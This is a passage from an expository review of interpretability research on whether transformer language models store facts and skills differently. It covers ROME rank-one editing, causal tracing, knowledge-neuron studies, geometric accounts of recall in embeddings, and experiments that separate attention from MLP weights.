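*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) provides the causal evidence for enrichment. It uses causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt. The first run is normal. In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for the subject, so that the model usually no longer gives the right answer. In the third, they keep the same noise but restore one internal vector to its value from the first run. If the right answer becomes more likely again, that vector carried information the model needed.

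"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, by adding noise to the subject's embeddings and then restoring individual internal vectors to their original values. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only an MLP's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The paper concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

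### Rewriting one association

Meng and colleagues then tested this conclusion by writing new facts directly into the weights, using a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME uses the words "key" and "value" differently from Geva and colleagues, for whom each neuron has its own key and value. In ROME, the key $k$ is the list of all the neuron activations in a layer at one moment, and the value $v$ is the layer's whole output. The second matrix of the MLP, $W$, maps the key to the value, so $Wk = v$.

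Suppose someone wants to move the Space Needle to Paris. The key $k_*$ is the average of the activations at the last token of "Space Needle", taken over a set of short random texts that end in the name. A search then finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it at that token. The search includes a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a", since the tower should remain a tower. The last step changes the matrix:

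$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the gap between the output the editor wants and the layer's current output. The row $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$ measures how closely any key resembles $k_*$. The matrix $C$ records how the components of keys vary together in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The edit is "rank one" because the change is a single column times a single row.

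On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% of the time after an edit to one matrix in one layer.

### How widely a key matches

The formula also determines what an edit does to everything else in the layer. Write $\Delta = v_* - Wk_*$ for the change at the edited key. The output at any other key $k$ then shifts by

$$\hat Wk - Wk = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,\Delta$$

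Suppose the Space Needle has the key $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and the Smith Tower, another Seattle landmark, has the key $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Let $C$ be the identity matrix, so that it has no effect. Rewriting the value at $k_1$ from Seattle to Paris shifts the output at $k_1$ by $\Delta$ and the output at $k_2$ by $0.6\Delta$, because $k_1 \cdot k_2 = 0.6$.

The matrix $C$ is meant to prevent this. If it is computed from the two keys, $C^{-1}k_1$ is $(1, -0.75)$. The dot product of this vector with $k_2$ is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$, so the edit changes the stored location of the Space Needle but not that of the Smith Tower.

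Now suppose that keys have 100 components. The first is 0.6 in every context, and the other 99 vary with the context and together have length 0.8. An edit with $k_* = (1, 0, \ldots, 0)$ targets only the shared component, so it shifts the output by $0.6\Delta$ in every context. If $\Delta$ makes French words more likely, the same kind of edit that changed where the model places a tower now gives it a general tendency toward French.

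$C$ can't prevent this if it comes from many contexts whose particular components average out to zero. Those components then don't predict the shared one, so the formula can't use them to make a correction. The table gives the shift, as a fraction of $\Delta$, in a second context whose particular components are at right angles to those of the first.

| Edit aimed at | $C$ is the identity | $C$ from many varied contexts |
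|---|---|---|
| The full key of one context | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| The component that all contexts share | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The correction that keeps an edited fact from spreading leaves an edited disposition as broad as before. A key-value association can hold either a fact or a disposition, and the two differ in how widely the key matches. The difference is one of degree, because many keys fall between "Space Needle" and "every prompt", such as one that matches medical questions or one that matches prompts in French.

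Real MLPs also contain the extreme case. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes out the constant terms that Geva and colleagues omitted:

$$\phi(xW_K + b_K)\,W_V + b_V$$

The layer adds $b_V$ whatever the input is, so $b_V$ acts as a value whose key matches everything. ROME edits narrower associations, and these need not be facts. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies it to moral judgments in GPT-2 XL and builds the update from the last token of the phrase that describes the action. A judgment about a single action is about as narrow as a fact about a single tower, and the algebra of the update is the same for both.

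The objection that the key-value format is too general to explain anything is mostly right. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes that ROME starts from the observation that any linear transformation can count as an associative memory, and it applies the method to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. If every matrix is a key-value store, calling facts key-value associations doesn't distinguish them from anything else. The toy example shows that trained networks could give facts narrow keys and dispositions wide ones, but whether they do is still an open question. A disposition might just as well depend on attention.

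### Editing grammar with tools made for facts

If the format is that general, tools for editing facts should also work on things that aren't facts. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried these tools on grammatical agreement, such as the rule that "horses" takes "those" rather than "that". Following such a rule is closer to a skill than to knowing a fact about the world.

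Niu and colleagues began with a method for finding "knowledge neurons" that Damai Dai and others published in 2022. It estimates how much each MLP neuron contributes to a prediction and keeps the two to five that contribute most across many prompts. Niu's team ran it on BERT, an older model that fills gaps in sentences, with 1,000 pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". Two neurons stood out, one for the singular and one for the plural. The method identified the plural neuron for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those". Switching that neuron off also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely. The neurons for grammatical agreement were about as concentrated as those for facts and were in the same top layers.

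The effects were weak, however. Suppressing the neurons changed the model's choice between the right and the wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases. The method also does poorly on facts, with success rates between 1.66% and 47.86% depending on the model and the test. The plural neuron doesn't quite follow the grammatical rule. Switching it off made "scattered" less likely because that word usually comes before a plural noun, even though "scattered rioting" is also grammatical.

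ROME changed the model's output far more reliably, succeeding on between 96% and 100% of the edited statements. But the edits were oddly narrow:

- After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". It still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", and "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada".
- After an edit that sent people with a toothache to a lawyer, it still sent people with "tooth pain" to a dentist.
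- After an edit from "The authors near the taxi drivers are" to "is", it also wrote "The authors near the dancers is". The pilots near the dancers kept their "are".

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. They have a good case against the word "knowledge", since a person who learned that Rome had become Canada's capital could also say which country has Rome as its capital. But this is a weak objection to the key-value format. An entry with "Canada" as its key has no effect on a prompt that starts from "Rome", so a key-value memory should fail to reverse the fact.

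The agreement results also fit the idea that keys differ in width. The plural neuron responds to many nouns, and switching it off shifted many words at once. The edit with "the authors" as its key changed the verb for that subject only. The comparison is loose because the two interventions were on different models and different rules. Niu and colleagues suggest that facts and grammar may depend on the same mechanism. Their evidence supports this for a rule that the model follows almost without exception, but they didn't test a tendency that the model could act against.

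They also repeated the causal tracing. They saw no division between an early MLP stage and a late attention stage in the traces for grammar, or in many of the traces for facts.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase and others, had already questioned the use of successful edits as evidence of where a model stores information. Many studies find the place where a model seems to store something, edit the model there and treat a successful edit as confirmation. The paper points out that such an edit doesn't show whether edits work better where the tracing signal is stronger, whether editing that place was necessary, or whether editing another place would have worked better. In Niu and colleagues' summary, the results of causal tracing did not match the effects of ROME edits.

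This mismatch is less surprising given that Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. Because the layers share one residual stream, an edit in one can override what another contributed. A successful edit therefore shows that a place can hold a fact, but it is little evidence of where training put the fact. The same applies to dispositions. If editing an MLP stops a model from flattering people, the flattery need not have come from that MLP.

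Niu and colleagues agree with Hase's group about the tracing but draw a different conclusion. Hase's group had suggested that better mechanistic understanding may not always help people change a model's behavior. Niu and colleagues reply that the understanding was too narrow because it covered only MLPs, and that researchers should study the whole path through attention and MLPs together. So far this is a proposal, since methods for finding such paths worked on only a small set of tasks when they wrote.

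### Facts in the geometry of embeddings

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) give an account in which the MLP stores no facts. They consider $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, such as birthplace or occupation. Each relation assigns every subject one attribute at random, so there are $NR$ facts to memorize. If each subject's vector is random and fixed, the attention or MLP weights must store all the facts, and the number of these weights must grow in proportion to $NR$. But a transformer also learns its input embeddings, and it could store the facts there.

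Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this works by constructing such a network. Each attribute gets a code of $+1$s and $-1$s, and the embedding of a subject is a stack of $R$ codes, one for each relation. The embedding of a relation contains just its number $j$. Attention brings the subject and the relation together at one position. The MLP then has to keep block $j$ of the stack and delete the rest. For each block $\ell$ it computes a gate $f_\ell(j)$, which is 0 if $\ell = j$ and at least 2 otherwise, and it outputs

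$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{R} \left( [v_\ell - f_\ell(j)]_+ - [-v_\ell - f_\ell(j)]_+ \right)$$

Here $v_\ell$ is the code in block $\ell$, and $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative numbers into zero. If the gate is 0, an entry of $+1$ gives $1 - 0 = 1$ and an entry of $-1$ gives $0 - 1 = -1$, so the code comes through unchanged. If the gate is 2 or more, the quantities inside both brackets are negative, so the block's output is zero. The MLP only selects which block comes through, and it would work equally well for any other set of facts.

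The embedding needs $6R\log_2 N + 1$ dimensions. For $N = 4{,}096$ subjects and $R = 16$ relations this comes to 1,153, and doubling the number of subjects adds only 96. The total number of parameters is not much smaller than before, because every subject has its own embedding and the facts are now stored there. An embedding table is also a lookup table, with the token as its key and all the token's attributes as its value. The dispute is therefore more about where the lookup happens and what the MLP contributes than about whether the model does a lookup.

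The researchers also trained one-layer transformers to test whether training finds the kind of solution they had proved to exist. With 16 relations and learned embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough to memorize all 65,536 facts. When they froze the embeddings at random values, the model needed 512 dimensions. They then varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768. The required dimension rose with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the model learned its embeddings, and much faster when the embeddings were frozen.

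The most telling experiment tests whether the MLP itself stores the facts. After training, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the network and invented a new set of random facts. They then replaced each subject's embedding with one calculated to encode the new answers in the format the network had learned. If the MLP had stored the old facts, accuracy on the new ones should have been at chance, but the frozen MLP reached substantial accuracy. The same procedure gave near-chance accuracy in the networks trained with random embeddings, so those networks had evidently memorized the facts in another way.

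The errors support the same conclusion. With only 48 dimensions, the model got 59% of the facts right, and in 84% of its errors it gave another attribute of the correct subject, such as a person's employer instead of her birthplace. Random guessing would produce that kind of error 0.37% of the time. In a model with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy, 39% of the errors were of this kind.

Key-value memory is an option again when a question takes several steps, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?". To answer in one pass, a network needs either a key-value MLP about as wide as the number of facts or an embedding that grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the model can write down the intermediate answer, the small network for single facts is enough, because each name it writes brings in a new embedding with that person's attributes. The format a network uses may therefore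 depend on its size and on whether it can write out intermediate answers.

The evidence from real language models is much weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five pretrained models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Each probe took the vector at the subject and predicted the direction that the model uses to output the answer. On a benchmark built from Wikipedia, the probes for three of the models ranked the right answer first in 53% to 55% of cases, while always guessing the most common answer would have scored 14% to 18%. This shows that the attributes are present in a simple form, but not that the models answer by selecting among them. The researchers didn't repeat the swapping or freezing experiments on pretrained models, and they acknowledge that their evidence there is only correlational.

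The probe results are also consistent with the older account. For facts about people, the average score (1 would mean that the right answer always ranks first) was 0.44 at the input embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually well past the middle of the network. Something between the embeddings and that layer adds attributes to the subject's vector, and the MLPs that Meng and colleagues identified are the obvious candidates. A name like "Space Needle" also spans several tokens, so it has no single embedding that could contain its facts. In a large model, MLPs may well add the attributes to the residual stream by key-value lookup, and later layers may then select among them. If so, the two accounts describe successive stages of one process.

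If the geometric account is even partly right, factual recall combines embeddings that contain the facts with a general selector that works on whatever content it receives. This division resembles the one between fact and skill, except that both parts belong to what people call knowing a fact. The experiments tested only arbitrary pairings, so their results don't extend to dispositions.

### Stored facts that a model can't use

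Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a similar division in how models learn. They trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with six sentences giving details such as birth date, university and employer. The models memorized the text almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had only one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model answered 9.7% of the new questions correctly. Varying the text fixed this, but using larger models or making many more passes over the text did not.

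| Biographies in pretraining | Questions about the other half answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One per person, fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

Probes on the network's last layer showed why. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe predicted the employer with about 2% accuracy at most positions, and with nearly 100% accuracy only at the token just before the employer's name. In the model trained on varied biographies, accuracy was close to 100% immediately after the person's name. The first model had learned something like "born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT, therefore works at Meta". In key-value terms, the key for the employer was all the preceding sentences. A question contains only the person's name, which produces a different key that matches nothing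 useful. Birth date was a partial exception, with 33% of questions answered correctly, because it always came straight after the name.

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, found the same kind of failure in large pretrained models. They trained one version of Llama 3 8B on texts that stated facts about invented countries and cities directly, in ten different wordings, and another on texts that conveyed the facts indirectly, for example by assigning colors to several cities and adding that the capital has the color green. Both versions answered simple questions perfectly, but on questions that required combining two facts, the first scored 38.8% and the second 92.5%. The version trained on direct statements was also about as likely to name the right city after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is".

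Zhang and colleagues then reset the newly learned weights layer by layer. The model's ability to answer simple questions after learning from plain statements depended on the middle layers, while the more usable form of the knowledge depended on the lowest third. (Layer 15, where the effect peaked in Meng and colleagues' causal tracing, is also about a third of the way up the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL.) So a single fact can be stored in two forms in different places, only one of which supports reasoning. This makes it harder to argue that dispositions differ in kind from facts because they occupy different layers.

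To use a stored fact, a model thus needs a key that a question can produce and a procedure for getting from the question to the key and from the key to the answer. The model may learn the procedure before the facts. When Zucchet and colleagues trained an 8-layer model on similar biographies, it soon learned which answers were common. Its performance then plateaued for a long time at the level of a model with no information about any individual. The attention patterns for recall formed during this plateau, and the model learned who had studied where only afterwards. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that was past the plateau, the new model learned without a plateau.

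Allen-Zhu and Li's result therefore complicates any comparison between facts and dispositions, because using a stored fact requires a retrieval procedure that thousands of facts share. A model that fails a test of factual knowledge after an intervention may still hold the facts, as Peng and colleagues concluded about their small transformer. If a model can recite a biography word for word but can't answer a question about the person, it has stored the fact but lacks the skill needed to know it in the everyday sense.

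## Whether facts and skills depend on different parts of the network

The key-value account puts facts in the MLPs, and only attention moves information between words, so MLPs might store facts while attention carries out procedures. Peng and colleagues tested this by training one group of weights at a time. They found that facts and skills do depend on different parts of the network, but only to a degree. Other experiments, on the attention heads, training texts and weights behind an answer, suggest that the clearer distinction may be between what a model reads in the prompt and what it has to supply from its weights. Some skills, like facts, have to come from the weights.

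### Random sequences and graph searches

The transformer in the main experiment has 8 layers and 25 million parameters. As a stand-in for facts, Peng and colleagues used sequences of 64 tokens, each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. No rule predicts the next token, so the model can get it right reliably only by having stored the sequence. Picking one token out of 2,048 takes $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits of information, and the 63 tokens after the first therefore hold 693 bits. The amount a model has memorized is the number of those bits it no longer needs:

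$$\max\left\{0,\; 63 \times 11 + \sum_{t=2}^{64} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right\}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct token $x_t$ given the true tokens before it. A model that assigns every correct token a probability of 1 has memorized all 693 bits, and one that assigns each a probability of 1/2 has memorized 630.

The skill was searching a graph, a set of 32 points joined by lines. The prompt listed the lines, a starting point and a target, and the model had to write out the lines a search would follow. Suppose the search starts at A, which is joined to B and C, and B is also joined to D. A breadth-first search looks at all of A's neighbors before going further, so it lists A–B, A–C, B–D. A depth-first search follows one branch to its end before trying another, so it lists A–B, B–D, A–C. The test graphs were new to the model, and an answer counted as correct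 only if the whole list was right.

The first stage trained all the weights on 196,000 random sequences and breadth-first search together. The model then searched 93.25% of new graphs correctly and stored 3.6 bits per parameter. That is about 90 million of the sequences' roughly 136 million bits, so its memory was full. The second stage trained only one group of weights, on either depth-first search or a new set of sequences.

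The MLPs have 15.7 million weights, while QK (which determines where attention reads from) and VO (which determines what it copies) have 4.2 million each. To control for size, the researchers added two runs that each trained only about 4.2 million MLP weights. One run trained a random subset of the neurons. The other used LoRA, which freezes the original matrices and trains a small addition to each.

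| Weights that could change | New search learned | New sequences (bits per trained weight) | Old sequences kept after learning the new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK | about 91.2% | 1.54 | 54% |
| VO | about 91.2% | 2.30 | 19% |
| All MLP weights | 90.5% | 2.80 | 28% |
| Random MLP neurons | 86.1–86.5% | 2.70 | 39% |
| MLP with LoRA | 86.1–86.5% | 2.60 | 26% |

The first two columns of results form a double dissociation, though the margins are modest: attention weights learned the search better, and MLPs stored more per weight. With all their weights free, the MLPs came within a point of attention on the search, and the gap grew to about five points only when the sizes matched. VO stored 82% as much per weight as the MLPs did. None of these runs failed outright, though one would expect some to fail if facts and skills each needed their own part of the network.

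Training QK taught the search as well as training VO did, but training VO destroyed far more of the old memory, so the last column can't be predicted from the others. The damage was also uneven in the opposite direction, when a model that had learned the search was trained on new sequences. No version could then complete a whole breadth-first search. When given the correct steps so far and asked only for the next token, the model was right 49.0% of the time if only the MLPs had been trained, 22.8% if only QK had, and almost never if only VO had.

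### Resetting one part

Training one group of weights, like successfully editing a network, shows where the network can store something but not where ordinary training stores it. Peng and colleagues therefore took fully trained models, reset one group of weights to random values, retrained the whole network and observed what it recovered.

For breadth-first search, every version eventually returned to near-perfect accuracy, so the researchers compared how quickly each one recovered. Recovery was fastest after an MLP reset, slower after a VO reset, slower still after a QK reset, and slowest after a reset of all the attention weights. The model recovered quickly from the MLP reset even though MLPs make up more than half of it, so most of the procedure had evidently survived in the attention weights.

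To test memory, the researchers used a model trained only on random sequences. After the reset, they retrained it on 10% of the sequences and tested it on the other 90%. A model can't relearn a random sequence without seeing it again, so anything it recalled from the 90% must have been stored in the weights that weren't reset.

At the lightest load, about 42% of the untrained memory came back after a QK reset and 35% after a VO reset, but none after an MLP reset. The model apparently stored the sequences preferentially in the MLPs, even though QK or VO alone had room for all of them. The contrast shrank with more sequences. At the heaviest load, which was more than the whole model could hold, about 1.8% came back after a QK or VO reset and 0.26% after an MLP reset. The small rise in recovery after an MLP reset suggests that attention stores some of the overflow once the MLPs are full.

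The zero is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because resetting the MLPs wipes out the largest part of the network, and a model retrained on a tenth of the data might fail to read memories that still exist elsewhere. But another result agrees with it. When the researchers mixed just 1% of the old sequences into the training on depth-first search, the share of old memory that survived rose from 19% to 75.5% for VO training and from 28% to 56.3% for MLP training. One percent of the sequences can't teach a model the other 99%, so most of the memory that VO training seemed to destroy was still there but inaccessible. The smaller gain for MLP training shows that it did more lasting harm.

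### A pretrained language model

Peng and colleagues repeated the training part of the experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba. The three skills were predicting a program's output, turning a dialogue into a command for another piece of software, and answering from a passage even when it contradicts what the model learned earlier. For facts, they trained the model on about 15,000 trivia questions and tested it on the same questions. The last column of the table gives the share of the model's earlier correct trivia answers that it still gave after learning to predict program output.

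| Weights that could change | Program output | Dialogue to command | Following the passage | New facts recalled | Old facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK | 29.4% | 55.6% | 91.7% | 1.0% | 67.2% |
| VO | 29.2% | 53.5% | 94.5% | 30.0% | 33.0% |
| MLP | 21.1% | 41.3% | 80.7% | 92.2% | 6.8% |

The split is much sharper than in the small model. Training the MLPs taught the model nearly all the facts, while training QK taught it almost none. Size may explain part of this gap, because MLPs hold most of the weights in a typical transformer and the researchers didn't test size-matched MLPs here. But size can't explain the results on skills, where training attention worked better despite its fewer weights. MLP training also damaged old facts more than VO training did, the reverse of the main result in the small model. The researchers suggest that realistic tasks keep using stored knowledge,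 which helps VO keep its access to that knowledge, much as the 1% of old sequences did.

### What the dissociation separates

On two of the four tests for a difference in kind (place and separability), these results favor a difference between the facts and skills that the researchers chose. How far this generalizes depends on the choice of tasks.

A random sequence is a poor substitute for a fact. It has no subject or relation and can't be paraphrased, so a model can only be tested on how the sequence continues. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could reproduce biographies in this way and still fail to answer where a person worked. The trivia questions are closer to facts, but the model had to recall them in the wording it had trained on, so they also tested memorization.

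More importantly, the graph search, program and dialogue tasks all require the model to pick out pieces of the prompt and move them around, which only attention can do. The researchers deliberately chose tasks whose answers the model couldn't recall from its weights. This makes the comparison clean, but it also confounds skill with working on the prompt. The double dissociation may therefore reflect whether the material is in the prompt or in the weights, rather than whether the model is carrying out a procedure or recalling a fact. McClelland and Lupyan's past-tense network shows that two tasks can dissociate because they make different demands, even if they share a mechanism. A better test would use a skill that needs little from the prompt, such as mental arithmetic. Peng and colleagues classify mathematics as a mixture because it requires both remembering theorems and working on the given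 problem.

A graph search isn't a disposition either, because it has a right answer and the experiment measures whether the model can find it. Following the passage comes closest to a disposition, because a model that knows one answer and reads another could give either, and training changes which one it gives. Attention learned this better than the MLPs did. Following the passage was also the only skill that got noticeably worse when the MLPs learned new facts, perhaps because those facts strengthened the competing answer. But the score required the model's first line to match the passage's answer exactly, so some of what the model learned may have been the format of a reply, and the result is at most weak evidence about dispositions.

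### Switching off heads and layers

Other researchers have looked for the division inside trained models by disabling parts and testing whether recall or reasoning gets worse. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) report the clearest separation in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*. When they disabled the layers, heads and neurons most active during recall in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, factual accuracy fell by 15% and reasoning by about 2%. When they disabled the parts most active during reasoning, reasoning fell by 14% and recall by 3%.

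That would be a double dissociation in a single trained model, but it rests on 60 prompts, 30 of each type. If the percentages are points of accuracy, a 15% drop is four or five fewer correct answers. One of the sample reasoning questions asks which continent Paris is in if Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe, and most models could answer that from memory. The paper is also inconsistent about where the parts are. Fartale and colleagues write that early layers handle recall and late ones reasoning, but their cross-checked list assigns reasoning to layers 1, 2 and 18 and recall to fifteen layers between 3 and 25. They extend the pattern to Llama and Mistral models in the abstract but list both families as future work in the conclusion.

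*Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of attention heads, has more mixed results. The researchers split 570 questions into 3,402 smaller steps and labeled each step by what it required, such as finding something in the prompt, recalling stored knowledge or calculating. They trained a classifier to predict these labels from the heads' outputs. They then took the heads it relied on most for each label and reduced their outputs to almost zero. Their accuracy score is the share of replies that stayed close to the original, so it measures disruption more than error.

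| Model and silenced heads | Finding in the prompt | Recalling stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, random heads | 75.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompt heads | 38.2% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, recall heads | 71.2% | 30.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random heads | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt heads | 8.2% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall heads | 75.3% | 38.4% |

In Qwen3-8B, the heads for recalling stored knowledge and the heads for reading the prompt have clearly separate functions. In Llama-3.1-8B, silencing the prompt-reading heads disturbed recall even more than silencing the recall heads did. In both models, recalling a fact depends on attention, as expected if attention gives access to what the MLPs store. Calculation was harder to trace to particular heads. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, silencing the "math" heads left 80.1% of the calculation steps intact, compared with 69.7% for random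 heads. So a skill may well depend on attention without depending on any small set of heads that a classifier can find.

Such maps also differ between model families. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of simple logic problems, assigns heads to several roles and then disables the top heads in each role.

In that study, disabling the heads for a particular role hurt Qwen3 models far more than disabling random heads. In Llama 3.1, disabling eight heads of any role caused nearly all of the decline, and disabling more added little. Mistral got much worse even when the disabled heads were random.

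In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and other models. They conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend on early layers and reasoning on deeper ones. On a test of everyday common sense, only removing early layers did much harm, lowering scores by up to 30 points. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, removing a single middle or late layer from Qwen3-8B could lower the score by more than 50 points.

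But the two tests also differed in scoring. For common sense, the model only had to give the right option a higher probability than the others, whereas for GSM8K it had to write out a solution. Song and colleagues tested the same model both ways on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. When they scored it by probabilities, the damage was concentrated in the earliest layers. When it had to write its answer, middle and deep layers became important too. Since the questions were the same, at least part of the apparent gap between knowledge and reasoning may come from the difference between ranking answers and writing them. This weakens any claim about where knowledge and reasoning are located that relies on comparing tasks with different scoring.

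A model's activations can differ between the two kinds of task even if the same parts produce them. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the right option from a model's activations before it began to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probes were more accurate than always choosing the most common answer, by 69 and 22 points on two tests of knowledge and by 18 and 11 points on tests of logic and mathematics. In two other models, the probes for logic and mathematics barely beat that baseline. This may be because a model can retrieve a fact before it writes anything but has to work out a calculation as it writes. That would be a difference in timing, and Wang and colleagues make no causal claim about parts of the network. They also found that a cruder measure, the share of near-zero activations in the lowest layers, didn't separate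 knowledge from reasoning. Adding the word "Answer:" to every prompt reshuffled the ranking of the 24 tests they compared.

### Which training texts an answer depends on

Facts and skills could share their weights and still come from different kinds of text. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined this with influence functions, which estimate how an answer's probability would change if a given document had counted for more in training. Retraining a large model once for each document is impossible, so the method uses an approximation:

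$$I(x) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x)$$

Here $\nabla L(x)$ describes how the model's error on document $x$ changes as the weights change, and $\nabla f$ does the same for the log-probability of the answer. The matrix $H$ describes how the total training error curves around the final weights. Roughly, a document scores high if learning from it would move the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

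The researchers ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, such as the slope of a line through two points. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

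For mathematics, text that shows how to do the calculation ranked highly. Code or formulas for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, while different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

The sample covered only a small part of the training data, so it might have lacked documents containing the mathematical answers. Ruis and colleagues checked and, for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, found answers to individual steps in sampled documents that had not ranked among the top 500. The models apparently depended less on these answers even though they were available.

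This is good evidence on how models learn, one of the four tests. The difference isn't quite the one Ryle described, because thirteen of the influential documents gave the equation for a slope, and an equation states a procedure that a reader can learn by being told. The study offers little support for a strict division by location. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers counted influence only through MLP weights and treated attention as fixed. The measured effect of the slope documents therefore came through the MLPs, the supposed store of facts. How much more effect they would have had through attention is unknown.

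### Widely shared and rarely used weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, also use the curvature of the training error, but they use it to divide up the weights. Curvature is high in a direction if a small change to the weights in that direction quickly makes the model's predictions worse. Each memorized text has a few directions of very high curvature, but these differ from text to text, so their curvature is low when averaged over many texts. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one text in a thousand and 0 for the rest has an average of 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average of 1. Low average curvature therefore suggests that the model uses a direction for few texts.

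The method splits an MLP matrix $W$ into simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$$

Each piece responds to an input pattern $v_j$ by writing an output pattern $u_i$ with strength $C_{ij}$, so it works like a small key-value association. Its estimated curvature is the product of how strongly ordinary text activates $v_j$ and how much the error depends on $u_i$. The researchers kept the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the matrices in the MLPs of layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers.

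| Type of task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Logic held up, but arithmetic fell further than factual recall, which would not be expected if the main division were between facts and skills. Among facts, accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, while accuracy on the heads of companies fell by 78%. Accuracy fell much less on questions whose source text was in the prompt than on questions the model had to answer from memory. This supports the suspicion that Peng and colleagues' double dissociation partly reflects whether the material is in the prompt or has to be recalled.

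One example shows how arithmetic could depend on the same kind of weights as facts. A word problem asks how many sheep three cities have altogether. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and found the right number for each city, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The example also makes the result compatible with the work of Ruis and colleagues, since a model could learn the steps from texts that explain them and still depend on rarely used weights for the individual sums. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether those weights contain memorized sums or a precise mechanism for adding.

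On the test of format, this result favors a difference of degree rather than kind. The pieces used by many texts have the same form as those used by few, and tasks differ in how much they depend on each. The evidence on separability is weaker because this is a single dissociation, with no opposite edit that harms logic and spares facts. The researchers also edited only MLPs, so the result doesn't show how attention would compare.

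In *Digital Metabolism*, Peng, Fang and Sun (2026; a different Peng) attempted a more drastic separation. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to lose 15 facts about which country a city is in, while keeping its ability to answer when the prompt contains the fact. Recall from memory fell from 100% to zero, but the model still answered every question correctly when given the text. A probe could no longer identify the facts from the activations in layer 20, though the researchers acknowledge that the facts might survive in other layers or in a form that such a probe can't read. Their training also penalized the model for giving the right answer without the text and rewarded it for giving the same answer with it. A model could meet both objectives by learning when to withhold an answer it still has, which would add a new disposition without removing the fact.

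## Whether dispositions are stored and removed differently from facts

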